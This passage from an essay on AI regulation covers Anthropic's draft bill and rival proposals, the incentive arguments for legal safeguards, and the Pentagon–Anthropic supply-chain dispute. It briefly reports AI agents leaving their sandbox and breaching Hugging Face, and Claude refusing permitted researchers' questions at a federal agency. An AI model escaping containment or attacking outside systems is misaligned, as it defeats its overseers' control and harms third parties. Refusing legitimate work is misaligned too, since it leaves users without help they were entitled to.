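Involving a judge is a sensible protection against arbitrary orders, but the word "imminent" is harder to justify. Suppose halting a model for a month costs USD 500 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing USD 50 billion if the model is dangerous. By the rule *p > c/h*, the halt is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If a judge took "imminent" to mean that the catastrophe was more likely than not, the government would have to wait until the probability passed 50%.

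The process is also too slow for some incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face a little over 30 hours after leaving their sandbox, so the attack would have been over before a 72-hour deadline expired. Only a stop that the developer controls can work for events that fast, and the law can at most require the developer to have one.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Exame reports that the draft preserves the government's powers under other laws. If both reports are accurate, the bill might not have prevented the Fable suspension, which the Commerce Department itself ordered under export law.

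Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft bill lets developers write and relax their own safety standards. It wants the government to set binding standards and to be able to test and inspect the systems. It also objected that the bill would override some state laws on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state law.

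Several rival proposals give the government more power or give it to different people.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than USD 1 billion of damage, from listed causes |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Danger from the model |
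| Amodei's outline (30 November 2026) | The government | Unacceptable risk to the public, or capabilities that have outrun safeguards |
| Casar and Sanders bill | Nobody would need to decide case by case | A permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would license evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would register them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

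A minister can issue an emergency order faster than a court can, but a minister's order is easier to abuse. A good compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. But the Commerce Department may be the wrong body to hold either power, because its main job is to promote American business. Cullen took offshore safety away from the Department of Energy for much the same reason.

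On 30 November Amodei published an outline that goes well beyond the October draft. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) lists its five elements. Developers would assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly report serious incidents. Government bodies would test the models and could block release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to InfoCom, licensed outside testers could also carry out the mandatory tests. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to employees'.

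The fourth element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an authority could extend, before a developer may use a much more capable model to help improve future models. If a developer takes 120 days to build a successor with its newest model's help, a 60-day wait would reduce its pace by a third and a 90-day wait by about 43%. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would reduce that pace by about 10%. These reductions are upper limits, because the developer could keep working with its older models during the wait.

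The fifth element would tie the pace of development to safety. Amodei considered limiting the computing power available for AI research, but prefers to forbid models that reach certain capabilities without a matching improvement in safety, because this rewards developers for making their models safer. This would, in effect, write a safeguard function into law. Its strictness would depend on who set the capability limits and who judged whether safety had improved enough, and the outline does not specify either.

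Under the outline, federal law would also be a minimum that states may exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm even when they comply. Both points address criticism of proposals like SB 813 and the October draft. Anthropic says it has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment, which is some evidence that Amodei would accept the delays he recommends.

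Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* think the outline would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban avoids having to judge whether each set of safeguards is enough. But someone would still have to define "superintelligent" and test models against the definition, so a ban, like the other proposals, needs a threshold.

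Australia announced its own AI regulator on 10 November 2026. How it compares with these proposals will depend mainly on whether it can refuse permission for a model or only investigate one already in use.

### The case for compulsion

The main argument for compelling safeguards is that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of two companies, a company that thought its rival would be careful with probability *q* expected to earn 3*q* by being careful and 1 + *q* by being careless, so being careful was the better choice only if *q* was above 50%.

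If the law imposes an expected penalty *e* on carelessness, being careful pays when *3q > 1 + q − e*, which gives

*q > (1 − e)/2*.

With *e* = 0.5, being careful is a company's better choice as long as it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to be careful. At *e* = 1 or more, it is the better choice whatever the company expects of its rival. The law can change behaviour without many fines, because each company also knows that its rival faces the same penalty.

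A rival outside the law's jurisdiction faces no such penalty. President Trump has cited competition with China as a reason for milder rules. According to InfoCom, Amodei replies that the United States could keep its lead, and so have room to be careful, if it stopped shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres. That would make caution easier for American developers, but it wouldn't make Chinese developers careful, and it depends on export controls working better than they often have.

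Legal compulsion also protects the people outside the company who would bear most of the harm but have no say in its decisions. A voluntary framework can't give them a say, because the company writes it.

### The case against compulsion

Regulators usually know less about AI than the companies do, as opponents point out, and the companies can pay experts far more. But a regulator may still make better decisions if the company has worse incentives. Suppose delaying a model's release costs USD 500 million and would avert USD 5 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 10%. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm would not choose to delay even if it were certain of the danger. A regulator that counted all of the harm, but misjudged the probability by up to a factor of three in either direction, would require a delay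 once the true probability reached some point between 3.3% and 30%.

The offshore regime reduces the knowledge problem further by making the operator produce the safety case, because finding a flaw in a safety case takes less knowledge than designing a platform. The regulator still needs staff who can recognise a flaw. It also needs access to evidence that the operator didn't select, which embedded evaluators would help provide.

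Rules can also become outdated. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss a dangerous model that a developer trained more efficiently, and a developer can add much of a model's ability after the main stage of training. Some laws provide for updates. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act, and a California agency must recommend updates to the definitions in SB 53. Cullen's answer was to replace detailed instructions, which can become obsolete, with goals. For example, an operator must show that it has controlled the risk of fire, but it can use any means that works.

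Goals leave more to judgement, though, so they work only if the regulator is willing to reject a company's claims. Under a weak regulator, a company could write that it had controlled its risks as far as was reasonable and carry on.

The third objection is that regulation helps established companies. A compliance programme that costs USD 20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning USD 20 billion, but 20% for one earning USD 100 million. Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted, which is a reason to read the bill carefully. But the USD 500 million thresholds in SB 53 and in Anthropic's framework protect small companies and, if anything, put larger developers at a disadvantage.

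Exempting small developers is risky, because a small company could one day train a very dangerous model cheaply. It would be better to exempt them from routine paperwork but require safeguards from any developer whose model crosses a capability threshold, since a model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when its developer has low revenue.

A government may also use its power over safety to punish a company or to get something else from it. The Fable suspension didn't establish that this had happened, but a court's findings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave grounds for the worry.

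### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

The laws so far set a minimum for safeguards. A government might also want a company to apply fewer restrictions than the company thinks right. In 2026, the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) tried to get Anthropic to do this.

The facts come mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of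 the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the department's business, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

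Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that Hegseth had acted under two separate statutes. Two courts therefore examined the matter and could reach different results.

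In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The evidence didn't fit that description, because Anthropic could not alter a model once the department had deployed it or see how the department used it, and because officials kept negotiating a contract after calling the company a threat. The statute also gave Hegseth no authority to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

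The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive was irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read § 4713, like the first statute, as requiring malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

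The department may therefore remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

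### Whether a state can compel weaker safeguards

The two prohibitions in Anthropic's policy were contract terms about what a customer may do, not safeguards set by assessed risk, and they didn't become stricter when a model reached a threshold. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically. Its objection to autonomous weapons came closest to a risk assessment. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for decisions that serious, so a more reliable model might resolve the objection. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible, and a better model wouldn't change that.

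The D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies to more than the contract terms, however. Refusal training, the most common safeguard in developers' frameworks, also builds in restrictions that stop a model from performing certain tasks. Steptoe reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. The California court found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. On the majority's reading, a department could treat a safeguard against biological misuse as a supply chain risk if it reasonably feared that the safeguard would block necessary work.

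In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for the America First Policy Institute that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon's interest is legitimate, since a commander needs to know before an operation whether a system will refuse an instruction. But the department can learn this by testing the model, as it already does before approving one, and it can choose another supplier, all without punishing the original supplier's other customers.

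A government can put considerable pressure on a company to change its safeguards by deciding what it buys. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to USD 200 million, and a smaller company might have given in. Loosening safeguards for one customer need not weaken the public product, since Claude Gov was already a separate version with fewer controls. The risk is greater if a developer keeps one model for everyone because it is cheaper, or if the weights of the less protected version leak.

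Nobody has tested whether the government can order a developer to remove a safeguard, rather than just refuse to buy the product. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but didn't, so neither court had to decide whether it allows such an order. A developer would probably argue that the Act lets the government claim priority for an existing product but not demand a different one, and that a model retrained to behave in a new way is a different product. The government could answer that it was asking only for the same model without a contract term. That answer would be fairly strong for Anthropic's two prohibitions but much weaker for a restriction trained into Claude, because removing that restriction would mean training another model.
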